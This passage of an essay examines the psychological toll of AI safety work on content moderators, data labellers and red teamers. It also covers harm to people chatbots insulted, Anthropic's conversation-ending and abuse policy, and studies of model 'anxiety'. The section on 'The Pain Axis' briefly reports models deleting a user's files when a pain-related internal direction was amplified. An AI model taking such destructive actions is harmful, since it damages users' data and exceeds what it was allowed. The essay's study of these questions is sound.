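| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | No interviews | 57.9% | 26.9% |

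Based on the questionnaires, about a quarter of the American moderators probably had PTSD, but clinicians diagnosed it in only one of the 19. Figures based on questionnaires alone may therefore overstate how many moderators have the disorder. Even so, the clinicians found more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group.

Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. This estimate is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group, so the true ratio could be very different. The researchers acknowledge that the study doesn't establish that moderation caused the illness. Some moderators may have had depression before they took the job.

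Moderators' daily hours of exposure to distressing content did not reliably predict their symptoms, perhaps because employers capped those hours, so they varied little. Stress, negative thoughts and avoidant coping were better predictors, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression. If these links are causal, employers could reduce the harm without removing all the distressing content.

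However, the results may not apply to the workers in Kenya. More than half of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and most could work from home at least some of the time. They also saw images and videos, while the Kenyan labellers on the ChatGPT project read text.

### What automated labelling changes

A filter that spares millions of users from abuse depends on examples labelled by people or models. Models now do much of the labelling, as they did for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 suggests that a developer needs relatively few careful human ratings. A developer today could probably build a toxicity filter with far fewer human readers than OpenAI used in 2021.

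Automation may make the job worse for the people who still label data. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as companies automate routine labelling, they increasingly leave people with hate speech, accounts of trauma and attacks on models. Total exposure could fall while each remaining worker's exposure rises.

Suppose a company has a million passages, of which 2 per cent are abusive, and each worker reads 200 passages a day. If people label everything, they read 20,000 abusive passages, and each worker reads about four of them a day. If a model instead labels the easy passages and sends people the 10,000 hardest, half of which are abusive, people read only 5,000 abusive passages, but each worker reads about 100 of them a day.

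Outsiders can't tell how much automation has reduced the harm unless a company publishes both the total number of abusive items that people read and the number per worker. Both figures would have to include contractors.

Some human judgement is hard to remove, because the cases that confuse a model may also confuse people. A Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story that began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. The documents Perrigo saw contained no answer. Even if a model labels such stories, someone still has to decide what the right label is, usually after reading some difficult examples.

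### Playing the abuser

Unlike labellers, who read what other people have written, red teamers have to think of the abuse themselves. A tester may spend hours writing as a white supremacist, pressing a model until it joins in, then record the result and start again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that taking an active part can cause guilt and shame that reading alone may not.

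Some direct evidence of harm comes from research by Zhang and colleagues, in which red teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. People who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. However, testers in an early Anthropic project generally felt positive about the work.

Much of the rest of the argument relies on analogy. The most relevant comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, as a chatbot does. The comparisons with soldiers who have killed and with slaughterhouse workers are less convincing, because those people harm living victims.

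Pendse and colleagues draw their proposed protections from other jobs:

- Actors "de-role" after a performance, using a routine that separates them from the character. A red teamer could use a different account and chat program for attacks, then discuss the experience with colleagues.
- Therapists can avoid exhaustion by taking a varied set of cases, so managers could rotate red teamers between subjects.
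- Conflict photographers learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly, and cut back when those signs appear.

They also suggest a professional body like the American actors' union, which could negotiate recovery time and health insurance across companies. Many red teamers are contractors without these benefits, and confidentiality agreements can make it risky for them to talk about the job. The suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether any of them works for red teamers.

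*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) pointed out that volunteers have even less protection, because they depend on whatever the organisers provide. It also found little empirical research on how red teaming affects people. A small experiment has since measured some of the short-term effects.

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who are often stereotyped as less able than people from universities in Seoul. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that stereotype. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

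Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The researchers measured the size of each effect with this formula:

d = average change / standard deviation of the individual changes

Distress rose with an effect size of 1.08, and negative emotions rose with an effect size of about 1. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 or more is large. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and had a lower opinion of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

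Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and some felt empowered by protecting others from biased AI. Workers can find a task both upsetting and worthwhile, so their wish to continue doesn't prove that the work is harmless.

The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from doing a hard, unfamiliar task or from answering questions about prejudice. It also measured distress only immediately afterwards. But the researchers had excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, so a less carefully screened group might have reacted more strongly. Another study could randomly assign testers to hostile or ordinary tasks and follow them for several months.

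Kim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people rate a conversation as more harmful when it stereotypes their own group. This gives developers a good reason to recruit members of that group, who may notice insults that others miss. But those recruits also have more reason to find the material painful. Giving them the work without paying for the extra burden would make a chatbot safer by adding to the harm they already suffer from prejudice.

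### People who never agreed

Red teamers at least know what they are testing, unlike the people Tay insulted and the Jewish users of X who came across Grok's posts. The evidence that these people received abuse is strong, because the chatbots' posts were public. Evidence of how the abuse affected them is mostly personal testimony, and there is no known survey of the people the chatbots insulted in the four public failures.

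Kim and colleagues' study, which an ethics board approved, is also a useful example of consent in research. The recruitment notice warned people about offensive content related to their education, and the researchers explained the risks again before starting. Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38 payment. Researchers trained in counselling watched for distress, then held a debriefing and told participants where to find free help.

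Meta AI asked users of the BlenderBot 3 demo only to confirm that they were over 18, accept a warning about its replies and promise not to provoke it. These checks were reasonable for a short conversation that users could leave at any time, but they didn't screen out people the replies might upset.

A consent box has a bigger weakness: it covers only the person who ticks it. If a user gets a chatbot to insult someone else and publishes the reply, the target hasn't consented. Neither have people whose private messages end up in training data, as happened with the chatbot Lee Luda.

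Ordinary research rules don't fully protect people from these harms. In the United States, the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research, generally requires researchers to explain foreseeable risks and let people refuse or withdraw. It usually doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own product trial. It also defines a participant mainly as someone about whom researchers collect information, so a stranger whom a chatbot insults may not count as one.

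The Common Rule allows some minimal-risk studies without consent, and a developer could argue that this reasoning covers a chatbot's insults, since one more insult on social media adds little to the risks of daily life. The argument is plausible for a single rude reply to someone who chose to talk to the bot, but much weaker for a chatbot that posts thousands of messages and lets a hostile group choose the target. The developer can't ask every possible target for permission, so it has to protect them in other ways, such as checking posts before they appear.

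### Could abuse harm the model?

Some people also worry that abuse could harm the AI system itself. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. The models were to use it only when the user asked them to, or in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. Jackson (2025) reports in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’* that they were not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of hurting themselves or others.

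That exception protects distressed users. Others lose little, because they can start a new conversation immediately or edit an earlier message and try again.

Anthropic said its models had shown "apparent distress" when dealing with harmful requests, but it did not claim that they suffer. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, the company was "highly uncertain" about whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether Claude's interests matter for their own sake, and called the feature a precaution with little downside in case they do.

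In October 2026 Anthropic also announced a rule for users, effective from 12 November. Its *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company says this means extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. This limit matters because a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026).

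Anthropic had not defined "abusive" or "cruel" when CBS News reported the policy change in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Anthropic says enforcement will still rely mainly on Claude's ability to end conversations, although the policy also allows the company to suspend users. A separate rule still requires outsiders to get permission before trying to jailbreak the company's models.

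Because the policy exempts research, it does little to reduce hostile input during development, when Anthropic pays people to attack its safeguards. If hostile messages could harm a model, the company would have to consider its own tests as well as its users' behaviour.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious and have rights, which he says could make a powerful system impossible to control. The journalist Kat Tenbarge, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), says technology companies will restrict violence against AI before they restrict violence against women and minorities. Her criticism is about priorities, and a company could answer it by doing more for the people its products harm, whatever it decides about Claude.

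### Changed output is not suffering

Experiments can show that hostile or upsetting input changes what a model writes. In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2025), Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure a person's current anxiety. Scores range from 20 to 80. GPT-4's answers scored about 31 at first and about 68 after reading accounts of traumatic events. The score was about 44 when relaxation exercises followed the accounts.

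Critics of such studies object to describing a program's output with words for human emotions. The questionnaire was designed for people, who can compare its statements with how they feel. A language model can produce the same answers because its training data contains many descriptions of frightened people, and an anxious answer is a likely continuation of a frightening story. The result therefore shows that upsetting text affects GPT-4's later answers, but not that GPT-4 feels anxious.

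A harmful input can change a chatbot's output in ways that matter even if the chatbot feels nothing. If a distressed person describes an assault, the developer needs to know whether the description makes the chatbot's advice worse. The developer can measure this without settling whether the chatbot is conscious, by comparing the advice it gives with and without the description.

A more recent study, *The Pain Axis*, examined 25 open-weight models and reported a direction in their internal numbers that corresponds to pain or harm directed at the model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, all 25 responded when the researchers used this direction, and in some cases models deleted a user's files. Someone then used the idea for an "AI torture chamber" in which chatbots produced desperate pleas.

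Engadget quoted one of those pleas: "I feel it in the hollow of my ribs". A language model has no ribs, so the phrase most likely comes from human writing about pain. A model also needs some way to represent pain to predict stories, medical records and poems. Strengthening that representation should produce more talk of pain whether or not the model feels anything, and the deleted files are a safety problem in either case.

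A model's reports can't settle whether it suffers, because developers influence those reports through training. If a company trained one copy of a model to say that insults hurt and another to say that they don't, neither copy's answer would be good evidence about what it experiences, if anything. So the evidence of suffering is far weaker for models than for workers and red teamers, who can describe their symptoms to a clinician and whose capacity to suffer nobody seriously doubts.
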